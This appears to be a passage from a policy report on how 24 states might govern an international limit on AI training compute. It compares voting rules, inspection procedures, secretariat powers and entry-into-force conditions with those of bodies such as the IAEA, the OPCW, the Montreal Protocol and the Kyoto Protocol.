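| US share of votes | Other states needed to pass a decision with the United States | Other states needed to pass one against it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (no cap) | 0 | Impossible |
| 40% | 11 | Impossible |
| 30% | 13 | 23 |
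| 20% | 14 | 20 |
| 4% (one vote each) | 16 | 17 |

If decisions need a two-thirds majority, capping the United States at 40% of the votes stops it from deciding alone but leaves it a veto, because the other members hold only 60%. The cap has to be below one third to remove the veto. Even at 30%, nearly all the other members would have to agree to overrule the United States.

Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications system, combined unanimity with weighted votes. According to Forethought, its interim rules of 1964 allocated votes by telephone traffic, which kept the American share above half. Members first sought unanimity on 14 kinds of important decision. If they failed, the United States needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, and so at least some European support. After 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions such as budgets and launches, so that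 the Europeans could not delay them indefinitely. The permanent rules of 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system.

Intelsat shows that a leading state can accept less control over time. But the United States wanted an international satellite system and could gain prestige by sharing it, whereas a compute limit would restrict the country's most valuable companies. Drafters can still use a voting rule that becomes easier to satisfy after a waiting period, because it gives members time to negotiate without letting them delay forever.

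Forethought's separate plan for an international project to build advanced AI is explicitly modeled in part on Intelsat. It would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the nine founding states. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary for American participation. But members would need the project's approval for their own training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and the plan does not list these approvals among its major decisions. The United States might therefore be able to decide a British application alone.

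Forethought's rule for major decisions is a *double majority*, which requires enough votes by weight and enough states. Applied to the 25 members with no cap, it would require two thirds of the weighted votes and 17 states. The United States would then need 16 partners to pass a decision, but the others still could not pass one it opposed. The EU makes it harder for one large state to block decisions. Its governments normally need 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, but at least four states must oppose a decision to block it on population. A compute body could use the same rule, so that the United States would need three allies to stop a decision that most other members supported.

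Weights are also hard to change. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, changes to members' shares need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it alone can veto them. Governments agreed in 2010 to give China and other emerging economies larger shares, but the reform did not take effect until January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. If a compute body uses weighted votes, its founding agreement should include a formula that recalculates the weights automatically.

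The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests that privileges and special vetoes can help keep major powers involved as their influence declines. This may be true of a state that has already joined, but the 24 states would be making a mistake if they built a veto into the agreement for a country that might never sign it.

### Consensus and the vote behind it

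Many organisations avoid these fights by seeking consensus. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) found an abrupt rise in the practice among 219 organisations. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because members with doubts can stay silent instead of objecting. In the earlier example, each member had a 20% chance of not accepting a proposal. If three quarters of those doubters stayed silent, the chance that all 24 members would let it pass would rise from 0.5% to 29%.

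Some organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, work by consensus in practice although their rules allow majority votes. Payton (2010) argues that states which expect to be in the minority push for such arrangements. The formal rule still matters because, as Blake and Payton point out, governments know who would win a vote, so a state that would lose one often sees little point in objecting. If the agreement does not allow a vote, a state can keep objecting without losing anything by it.

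The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia but not China, keep a common list of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they control. Any change needs consensus, so the other members cannot outvote Russia, which has blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, have instead made some progress outside the organisation by introducing similar national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment.

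The Conference on Disarmament requires consensus even to adopt its programme of work. Its 65 members have not concluded a treaty since India blocked the test ban in 1996. In 2009 they agreed on a programme that included talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which has less of this material than India, then objected to the procedural steps needed to begin. One state can therefore prevent a negotiation from starting.

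The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also tries to reach consensus, but its members can vote if they don't reach it. In June 2018 Britain proposed that OPCW staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, opposed the plan. Members adopted it by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two thirds of those voting, and the OPCW set up an investigation team. Under the Wassenaar rule, Russia's objection alone would have blocked the plan.

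The vote did not make its opponents cooperate. Russia has refused to recognise the team's work, and Syria's government at the time would not let the team into the country. The team still published findings that blamed Syrian forces, and in 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. A majority decision was enough because the staff could do much of the work without the opposing states. A lower compute limit, by contrast, has no effect in a country whose government refuses to apply it.

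Forethought summarises a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) of about 1,000 delegates at some 50 organisations. Delegates rated their organisation as worse at solving problems where it decided by consensus. The survey measures opinions and cannot show that the voting rule was the cause, since organisations may choose consensus because their problems are harder.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

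Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. Reversing the usual default, the inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's 41-member executive council votes against it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes three quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The council can stop a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

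For the 24 states, a similar rule would let an inspection go ahead unless 18 of the 22 members not involved in the dispute voted to stop it. Suppose each of the 22 is as likely to support the inspection as to oppose it. The inspection would then go ahead 99.8% of the time, compared with about 7% if it needed approval from two thirds of them.

Scher and colleagues cite the chemical weapons treaty as the model for their challenge inspections, but they require their council to approve each one. This omits the most valuable part of the treaty's procedure, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to block it. An AI developer can delete records or move a training run within days, so a debate about whether to inspect can help the developer even if the council eventually approves the inspection.

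A member could misuse the rule to harass a rival or learn a company's secrets. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspected state can shield sensitive items unrelated to the accusation, and the council may make an accuser pay for an abusive request. A compute body should copy both protections. It would have little experience to draw on, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources or inviting a counter-accusation, and no voting rule can remove those fears.

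### A rule for each type of decision

No single voting rule suits all the decisions of the 24 states. The table lists a suggested rule for each main type of decision. Under these rules, absent members count in the total so that a small meeting cannot decide for everyone.

| Decision | Suggested rule for the 24 states |
|---|---|
| Procedure and technical definitions | Simple majority (13) |
| Scheduled yearly reduction of the compute limit | Takes effect unless 13 vote to stop it for that year |
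| Further reduction of the limit | Consensus for 30 days, then two thirds (16) |
| Raising the limit | Three quarters (18) |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 18 vote to stop it; accuser and accused do not vote |
| Suspending a member's rights or benefits | 16 votes, without the accused |
| Export restrictions or sanctions | 18 votes, plus the consent of every state that must apply them |
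| Budget | 16 states that together pay two thirds of the contributions |

Procedural decisions need a low voting threshold because losing such a vote does members little harm and, as the Conference on Disarmament shows, a member that can veto procedure can block everything else. A change to a technical definition, such as how inspectors count FLOP, could tighten the limit without a vote on the limit itself. Any definition that would bring in runs previously below the limit should therefore need the same 16 votes as a reduction in the limit.

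Raising the limit should be harder than lowering it, because members can reverse an unnecessary reduction but cannot undo the training of a dangerous model. The scheduled reduction accounts for better methods, and the two-thirds vote lets members respond if a risk turns out to be worse than they thought. Thirty days is long enough to offer concessions to Britain or Germany, and the prospect of a vote gives both a reason to settle. Members may sometimes have to act faster, and a temporary change by the secretariat would then be better than a lower voting threshold.

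For export restrictions, the consent of the states that must apply them matters more than the number of votes. South Korea could lose far more from an embargo than most other members would gain, so the formula above would require a majority close to unanimity. If the other members outvoted South Korea, it would probably refuse to comply. The extra condition gives a veto only to members that would have to stop their own exports, so a state with no exports to stop could not block a Dutch refusal to sell.

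Equal votes on the budget would let 16 small contributors spend the money of eight large ones, while votes weighted by contribution would let the large ones cut funding for inspections they disliked. A double majority prevents the small contributors from setting the budget alone, but the large ones could still block it. The agreement should therefore keep the previous year's budget, adjusted for inflation, in force until members adopt a new one, so that nobody can stop inspections by withholding a vote.

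## What the secretariat may do without a vote

Under the voting rules suggested for the 24 states, members spend 30 days looking for consensus before they can lower the compute limit by a two-thirds vote. Ten thousand H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a developer that started one on the first day of the debate would finish before the vote unless someone could act sooner. The secretariat is the obvious choice for that role, because its staff would be the first to see developers' declarations and inspectors' reports.

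### From keeping records to changing a limit

A secretariat's weakest power is to keep records, such as a register of chips and training runs. It gains influence if it can also publish findings, propose limits and order inspections. Its strongest power would be to change a limit temporarily before members vote.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its inspectors broad powers but its head little independence. At sites under the agency's safeguards, its statute gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data and to anyone who works with the nuclear material. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Inspectors report a breach to the agency's head, who cannot act on the report alone and must pass it to the Board of Governors, a council of member states. The Board then tells the state to correct the breach and informs all members and the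 UN. Under early Board rules published by the IAEA, the head also had to report every two months, raise urgent facts immediately and attend Board meetings without a vote.

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, when OPCW staff doubt that a state is complying, they first discuss it with that state, then inform the executive council of anything they could not clear up. This spares a state embarrassment over an innocent mistake, but in a compute body the discussion could give a developer time to delete its training logs. Inspectors should copy the logs before the discussion starts.

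Neither text gives staff an express right to publish findings or lets them change a limit. At the OPCW, only a member can request a challenge inspection, and governments have been reluctant to accuse each other. A compute body should let its head request one too, but members should still be able to stop the inspection with 18 votes. But a request does not guarantee entry. In 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two sites in North Korea after American satellite photographs pointed to hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

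| Power | Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Chemical weapons body (OPCW) | Suggestion for the 24 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a register of chips |
| Publish findings | Head reports to the Board, which informs members and the UN | Staff report to the council | Yes, after the state concerned has had 14 days to reply |
| Propose limits | No express power | No express power | Yes |
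| Order inspections | Routine access to sites under safeguards | Routine inspections; only members request challenge inspections | Routine inspections, plus challenge requests that members can stop |
| Change a limit temporarily | No | No | Yes, but only downwards and for 60 days |

The secretariat's right to publish its findings without a vote is worth pressing for in the negotiations. If findings go only to a council, the accused state's allies can delay them or bargain over the wording. The secretariat can protect company secrets by publishing its conclusions and keeping the code and data behind them confidential.

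Some evidence suggests that organisations work better when their staff have more freedom. *Who performs better?*, by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, reports a survey in which delegates rated organisations with autonomous secretariats as better at solving problems, according to Forethought's summary. Governments may allow staff more freedom where the work is uncontroversial, which could explain the ratings. The summary does not list autonomous staff among the features that made an organisation seem more legitimate.

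Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, uses performance data to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that organisations fail mainly because states use them to promote narrow national interests, and less because officials exceed their instructions. Both studies support giving staff some discretion. But few of the organisations in such studies have staff who could halt a company's most valuable project, so the results provide little evidence on whether staff should hold the strongest power in the table.

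### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

The case for a strong secretariat depends partly on how fast the limit loses its effect. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed so far, a fixed limit permits nine times as much effective compute after two years. At sixfold, it permits 36 times as much. The table covers the range of recent estimates.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Effective compute under a fixed limit after 30 days | After one year | After two years |
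|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.04 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.09 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 6 times | 1.16 times | 6 times | 36 times |
| 10 times | 1.21 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 60 times | 1.40 times | 60 times | 3,600 times |

Gundlach gives the lowest figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding the training data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that are close together, including a guess by Dario Amodei, under which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months.

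Other methods give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. The compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few pairs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level on an index of test results. Its figure of 60 depends partly on how the author chose to weight each level.

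These estimates measure different things. A compute limit must account for everything a developer can build with the permitted calculations, including gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the improvement. Gundlach's figure is therefore too low for this purpose, even if it is accurate for what it measures. MIRI's estimate is closer to what a drafter needs, but it is less certain. Epoch AI warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A drafter could reasonably plan for a threefold improvement each year, as long as members can respond if it turns out to be tenfold.

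A fixed limit might itself slow the improvement, so that developers held to it gain less each year than the headline estimates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many better methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put progress over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the paper finds that the gain may be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past progress would have looked much smaller if runs had not kept growing.

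That would be of limited help to a body without the largest developers. Outsiders would keep training larger models, and members' companies could copy the outsiders' methods or train on their models' outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If methods also improve threefold a year, outsiders' effective compute grows 225-fold in two years, while that of a developer at the members' limit grows ninefold.

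Gradual improvement in training efficiency does not justify an emergency power. At threefold a year, efficiency rises only 9% during a 30-day wait, and the scheduled yearly reduction already deals with that. The danger is a sudden improvement. Suppose a researcher publishes a training method that needs a tenth of the compute. A model that used to take 10^26 FLOP to train would immediately fall within the members' limit of 10^25, and the first developer to use the method could finish training one within the month.

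### The 30-day rule in MIRI's drafts

Both of MIRI's draft treaties have a rule for such emergencies. In the November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can immediately change compute limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. *Article III* of MIRI's September 2025 draft (If Anyone Builds It) contains the same rule.

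The two drafts differ in what happens next because their councils vote differently. Suppose the head lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and the American government wants the old figure back. In the November draft, the United States can let the change lapse by withholding its consent, even if every other party supports it. If all 15 council members voted under the September draft, the United States would need seven others to vote with it. The last row of the table adds a version for the 24 states.

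| Rule | Needed to keep the lower limit | Who can make it lapse | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The United States and China | Either of them | Whichever of the two wants larger runs |
| September 2025 | 8 of 15, if all vote | Eight members | States that want larger runs, if they can find enough allies |
| The 24 states | 16 of 24 | Nine members | Members that want larger runs, until the next scheduled reduction |

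In all three versions, a deadlock restores the looser limit. Drafters could reverse this by keeping the lower figure until members vote to end it. But for the 24 states, this would let the head and a minority of members lower the limit permanently, which is supposed to take 16 votes. It would also encourage governments to choose a timid head. It seems better to let the change lapse and rely on the scheduled reduction, which continues whether or not members agree.

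The November draft is unclear on whether the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions on the first day of an emergency change. If either could, the 30 days would offer no protection in the most important case. Both drafts also use the word "changes", which could include raising a limit, and neither stops the head from reissuing the same change on day 31.

The 24 states can avoid these problems by adding a few clauses. The head should be able only to lower the limit, by at most a factor of ten, and should have to publish the reasons the same day. The change should last 60 days, because members need 30 days for consensus and some time to vote afterwards. If the change lapses, the head should need new evidence to lower the limit again.

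An emergency change must also apply to training runs already under way, or a developer could finish a run before the change affected it. The developer would pause the run and save the partly trained model. If it had rented ten thousand chips at $2 an hour each, 60 idle days would cost it almost $29 million. If members reject the change, the body should pay at least part of that cost. Having to pay would also discourage the head of the secretariat from acting on a weak suspicion.

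Scher and colleagues would give the technical body other powers that staff could use every day. It could pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities, and refuse a run if the developer withheld its code or data. It would keep a list of permitted training methods, and could exempt safe activities, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, from the limits. The power to pause a single run is the most useful to the 24 states, since it affects one company without changing the general rule. Exemptions are riskier because a company could describe a general model as medical research, so exemptions above the limit should need the same 18 votes as raising the limit.

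### How the Montreal Protocol changes its figures

A vote to keep the lower limit would be of little use if 24 parliaments then had to ratify the new figure. The Montreal Protocol avoids this by separating *adjustments* from *amendments*. An adjustment changes the limits or reduction deadlines for producing or consuming a chemical already listed, and it binds every member without new ratification. An amendment can add a new chemical, but it binds only the states that ratify it. In 1997 members adopted both kinds of change at one meeting under separate procedures, according to a United Nations notice.

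Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat must send members a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. Members seek consensus and, as a last resort, decide by a two-thirds majority of those present, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The original rule also required the votes of states that accounted for half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. The decision binds all members and normally takes effect six months after it is circulated, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

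Members have used the procedure often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from four meetings between 1990 and 1997 alone. One change in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced the figure 3.1 with 2.8 in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. Members adopted adjustments at that meeting on 7 December 1995. The main set took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

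With the six months' notice, such a change takes about 14 months from proposal to effect. That pace suits factories switching refrigerants, but if progress triples effective compute each year, a fixed compute limit would permit 3.6 times as much by then. The 24 states could use the same procedure with 30 days for each step. They should put the compute limit in an annex that members can adjust, along with other figures they may want to change, such as the limit on post-training or the size of a monitored cluster. Adding a subject that the annex left out, such as a ban on certain research, would still require an amendment.

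Parliaments might object to giving up control over future limits. A clause that no adjustment may take the limit below 10^23 FLOP, for example, could reassure them. Requiring separate majorities among states with and without AI developers would reassure Britain and Germany, but if only three members had developers, any two of them could block every reduction.

### What staff can learn about an outsider

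Secretariat staff can learn a good deal about a data centre in Texas from satellite images, electricity use, sales records and people who have worked there, although none of these rules lets staff enter the site.

Epoch AI's *Data centers* shows that a small organisation can survey large computing sites using mostly public sources. It covers 96 sites whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Four of the largest, all in the United States, each have the equivalent of 637,000 to 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, each site could pass 10^27 FLOP in about four to seven weeks.

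Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier work. They then study the images alongside building permits and company statements, and use models to estimate power and compute. Cooling equipment is the main visible clue, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the resulting margins of error as surprisingly narrow. A secretariat would have to develop some of the skills itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

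The method works best where companies must file public permits, as they often must in the United States. Permits help less in China, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report from November 2026 on one Huawei site there. An American government that resented the attention could also restrict access to permits.

Little evidence supports the lower limit of about 10 megawatts (MW) for reliable detection of data centres by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on a computer program that recognised every larger data centre in a set of images but missed all four smaller ones. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need permission to fly over the country. Obtaining electricity records usually requires help from local utilities, and a large, steady load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter.

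Sales records show more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, but located only 15% of the total at particular sites. The 24 states could improve on this because some of the suppliers are based in them. South Korea could require SK Hynix and Samsung to report how much high-bandwidth memory they deliver and to whom. If a chip designer received eight million memory units and used eight in each chip, it could make at most a million chips. Both companies would want strict secrecy, since their sales figures would help Micron.

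Only people inside a company are likely to know what its chips were doing. The secretariat could offer whistleblowers a secure channel, and members could offer them residence permits and lawyers. Neither could protect an engineer who stayed in Texas from dismissal or prosecution. A single informant may be mistaken or have a grudge, so staff should look for a second source before they publish an accusation.

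An outsider can estimate a site's computing capacity from its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put xAI's Colossus 2, the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. If each H100-equivalent needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the site can run about 676,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 2.7×10^20 FLOP per second, or about 2×10^27 FLOP over 90 days, which is twice the threshold of the loosest ban in the published proposals.

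The 1.4 kW figure suits older chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site with 237 MW for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects the same site to have 395 MW for 904,000, or 0.44 kW each. A 946 MW site with equipment that efficient could perform nearly 7×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The estimate could also be too high, because if the 946 MW included cooling and other overheads, less power would be left for chips and the result could fall to about 1.4×10^27 FLOP.

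Even a perfect estimate would only show the site's capacity. The same chips could do one run of 2×10^27 FLOP, 20 runs of 10^26, or no training at all if they were used to answer customers' questions. A developer could also spread one run over several sites, each of which looked too small for it. The secretariat should therefore publish a range, state its assumptions and describe the result as what the site could do. To penalize a specific run, members will also need documents or witnesses.

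### Choosing, paying and removing the head

A head who can pause training runs and publish findings about powerful states will make enemies, so the founders need to decide how secure the post should be. The IAEA's Board appoints the agency's head for four years with the approval of all members, and the statute sets no limit on reappointment. NTI (2021), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, lists IAEA heads who served 20, 16 and 12 years. The OPCW's head can serve at most two four-year terms, and both of MIRI's drafts set the same limit.

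The weakness of a renewable term is that by the third year the head needs the votes of governments that the staff inspect. A single six-year term would suit the 24 states better. Members could not keep a good head for longer, but they could hire an experienced deputy.

MIRI's drafts let the council recall the head. The September version requires two thirds of the votes, while the November version requires the United States and China to agree. Neither country could dismiss a head alone, but either could block a new appointment and leave the post empty. The 24 states should name a deputy who takes over all the head's powers, including the emergency power, until members fill the post.

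The OPCW's treaty has no recall clause, but in April 2002 members dismissed the organisation's first head, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States. The vote was 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the dismissal passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 states that took part. An international labour tribunal later ruled it unlawful. If the 24 states required a written reason and 18 votes out of all 24, members could not remove a head while half of them abstained.

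Governments can also control a secretariat through its budget. At the IAEA, the head drafts the budget and the Board submits it to the full membership, which approves it or sends it back. The OPCW's staff also draft its budget, which has one chapter for verification and another for administration. This separation is worth copying because it makes a cut in inspections visible. Both organisations broadly follow the UN's scale of contributions, under which richer states pay more. Scher and colleagues would have council members pay for everything, which only works if the members include rich states such as the United States and China.

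Carrying over the previous year's budget, as suggested for the 24 states, renews the secretariat's authority to spend but does not bring in the money. At the IAEA and the OPCW, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions. A state that owed 20 units a year to a body that spent 100 could therefore withhold nearly 40 before losing its vote. The 24 states could shorten the limit to one year and build a reserve that covers six months of inspections.

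### Secrecy and recruitment

Developers will resist inspections unless they trust the staff with their secrets. Scher and colleagues would require a developer to show the technical body all its training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP. Staff would read them under supervision, the system would log each access, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, according to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015). Most advantages in AI would not last five years, but engineers who sign such an agreement will still remember any useful methods they saw. The body could also bar former inspectors from working on large training runs for a year, though it would have to pay them for that year.

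Recruitment would be difficult anyway, and that restriction would make it harder. Most people who have trained the largest models work for American or Chinese companies, at salaries that an international body cannot match. The OPCW employs only citizens of its member states. If the 24 states copied this rule, they could not hire an American engineer, even one who already lived in London. The IAEA's statute has no such rule and puts competence and integrity first, while also considering members' contributions and the importance of recruiting widely.

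The 24 states should therefore open most posts to people of any nationality and reserve only the posts with access to unreleased models for citizens of member states. Americans who joined might still face pressure from their own government, which could use export-control law to restrict what they tell foreign colleagues. All recruits should have to sell their shares in AI companies. Some will refuse because those shares make up much of their wealth.

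Members' own testing institutes, such as the British AI Security Institute, could lend experts for a year or two. Because these experts will return to government jobs, they may hesitate to report a breach by their own country. The IAEA and the OPCW forbid their staff to take instructions from any government, and members promise not to influence them. The compute body could make such a promise easier to keep by paying borrowed staff itself and never sending them to inspect their own country.

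The head could appoint a board of outside scientists, as the OPCW's head does, for advice that involves no secrets. The OPCW's citizenship rule covers its staff but does not expressly cover its board, whose members serve as individuals. A professor in California or Beijing could help the 24 states decide how to count FLOP without seeing any company's code.

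## When the agreement starts, who may join later and how members leave

A signed agreement binds nobody until it meets its *entry-into-force condition*, the number or kind of states that must ratify it. A strict condition protects early members from bearing the burdens alone, but it also lets some governments delay the start and ask for something in return for ratifying.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP from 60 days after the second ratification. Two states without a large data centre between them could therefore bring the ban into force. There would be no inspectors at first, because the parties only promise to negotiate an enforcement agency later. The table compares this condition with stricter ones.

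| Starting condition | Example | Who can block the start |
|---|---|---|
| A number of states | Two in Miotti's draft, three for WAICO | No single state |
| Every state on a list | The 44 named in the nuclear test ban | Each state on the list |
| A share of the regulated activity | 55% of industrial countries' emissions in the Kyoto Protocol | States that together have more than 45% |
| A share of the economy and population | 20% of each in the ControlAI plan | No single state |

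### How Russia became decisive for the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 committed industrial countries to limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. It would take effect 90 days after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries that together accounted for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*).

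Industrial countries with up to 45% of the emissions could therefore stay out without stopping the protocol. The United States had about 36%, so it could not block the start alone. But after President Bush withdrew American support in 2001, countries with only another 9% could stay out. Russia had 17%, so the protocol could not start without it. More than 120 countries eventually ratified, but the protocol was still 11 percentage points short of the share of emissions it needed, according to *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol*.

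Russia gained a lot in return for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In the final rules, negotiators let it claim 33 million tonnes of carbon absorbed by its forests and other undeveloped land. They had tentatively agreed on 17 million a few months earlier, as Lyman reports. The environmental organisation Bellona adds that European countries made significant concessions in trade talks to win Russia over. Russia handed over its ratification documents in November 2004, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

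The Paris climate agreement of 2015 had a similar condition, requiring ratification by at least 55 states that produced at least 55% of world emissions. It took effect in less than a year, after the United States and China both ratified early. Requiring a share of the regulated activity can therefore work when the largest states want the agreement, but the founders of a body without those states cannot assume that they do.

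A long delay would also weaken a compute limit more than it did an emissions target. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed so far, a limit left unchanged for seven years would permit more than 2,000 times as much effective compute. The yearly reductions suggested for the 24 states should therefore start from the date of signature, even if the agreement takes effect later.

### A 55% condition for compute

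If the founders copied Kyoto's figure and required members to hold 55% of the world's AI compute before the agreement could start, the United States could block it by not joining. The United States has 72%, so all other countries together, including China, have only 28%. It could block the agreement in the same way under any requirement above 28%. The 24 states have at most 18%, so they could not meet even a 20% requirement by themselves.

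They could instead calculate the share using only the compute outside the United States and China, much as Kyoto's negotiators counted only industrial countries' emissions. The 55% requirement would then equal about 10% of the world total, which the 24 might reach. But a single country could easily end up able to block the start, as Russia was under Kyoto. If the Gulf states and others with a combined 40% of this smaller total stayed out, any remaining country with more than 5% could block it, including India, which has about 9%.

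The founders would also need to choose a date for the compute figures. Kyoto's condition used emissions from 1990, which no government could change afterwards. If the condition used current compute, a new data centre in Texas or Mumbai could reduce the founders' share while they waited for a parliament to vote.

### The 20% condition

ControlAI set its condition at 20% of world output and 20% of world population so that the group would be large enough to put real pressure on a superpower before any member bore the cost of trade restrictions. It also thinks the group could reach this size without a superpower's help.

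The rich democracies meet only half of this condition. The table uses approximate figures for 2026, with output measured at market exchange rates.

| Signatories | Share of world output | Share of world population | Can the agreement start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany, United Kingdom | 14% | 4% | No |
| EU, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
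| The same, with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same without India, but with Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 32% | 19% | No |
| The same without India, but with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

The EU and its five partners have about 760 million people and would need roughly 900 million more. India alone could supply them, which gives its government a strong bargaining position, though not a veto like Russia's. Without India, they would have to persuade four large countries at once. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have signed WAICO's agreement, so they would probably expect at least as much help with AI as China offers them.

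Neither superpower can block this condition, which is a clear advantage over one based on a share of compute. But output and population are poor measures of influence over chips. India and the G7 countries other than the United States would pass both tests without the Netherlands or South Korea. They would then have to start an embargo that didn't cover ASML's lithography machines or Korean memory.

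The 24 states would do better to start in two stages. After eight ratifications, the secretariat could start building its register and training inspectors. The compute limit would take effect after 16 ratifications, including those of any three of the five named states. Neither Britain nor Germany could delay the limit alone, and the smaller members would not be bound until some of the states with chips or AI developers were bound too. If the limit had not taken effect after three years, the states that had ratified could agree to apply it among themselves.

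### Terms for a large developer that joins later

A small state can join late by accepting the existing rules, which in Miotti's draft bind it 30 days after it submits its ratification. The United States would have more to lose and more to offer, so it would ask for better terms.

| Terms for the United States | What it gains | Cost to the 24 states |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all existing rules | An ordinary vote | None, but its companies must stop their largest runs at once |
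| Phase in the limit | Time to adjust | Larger runs continue for some years |
| Keep existing models | Its companies keep their lead in products | Members cannot train comparable models |
| Receive a special seat | Status, and possibly extra votes | Depends on the votes |

A phase-in is hard to design because the members' own limit falls threefold each year. If the members' limit was 10^25 FLOP when American companies joined, it would be about 1.1×10^24 two years later. American companies allowed to train up to 10^27 FLOP on joining would need their limit to fall thirtyfold each year to meet it by then. A tenfold yearly reduction would only bring them to 10^25, where the members started. Companies would also have an incentive to do their largest runs first, so the members should cap the total compute each company may use for training during the transition.

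The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep the weapons they had, while all other members gave up the right to acquire any. Many of those members still resent the division. The 24 states would have little choice but to let a company keep the AI models it already has, since they could not check that it had deleted every copy. But they could require the company to register those models and let members' institutes test them. Any further training of those models should count towards the limit on post-training.

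A guaranteed council seat did not persuade the United States to ratify the 1994 seabed agreement, so status alone probably would not attract it to a compute body. The members would give up little by offering it a permanent place on a technical committee. They should negotiate all these terms when the United States applies and record them in a separate accession agreement, because the American government would treat any concessions in the founding text as a starting point and ask for more.

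### How unanimity gives the newcomer a veto

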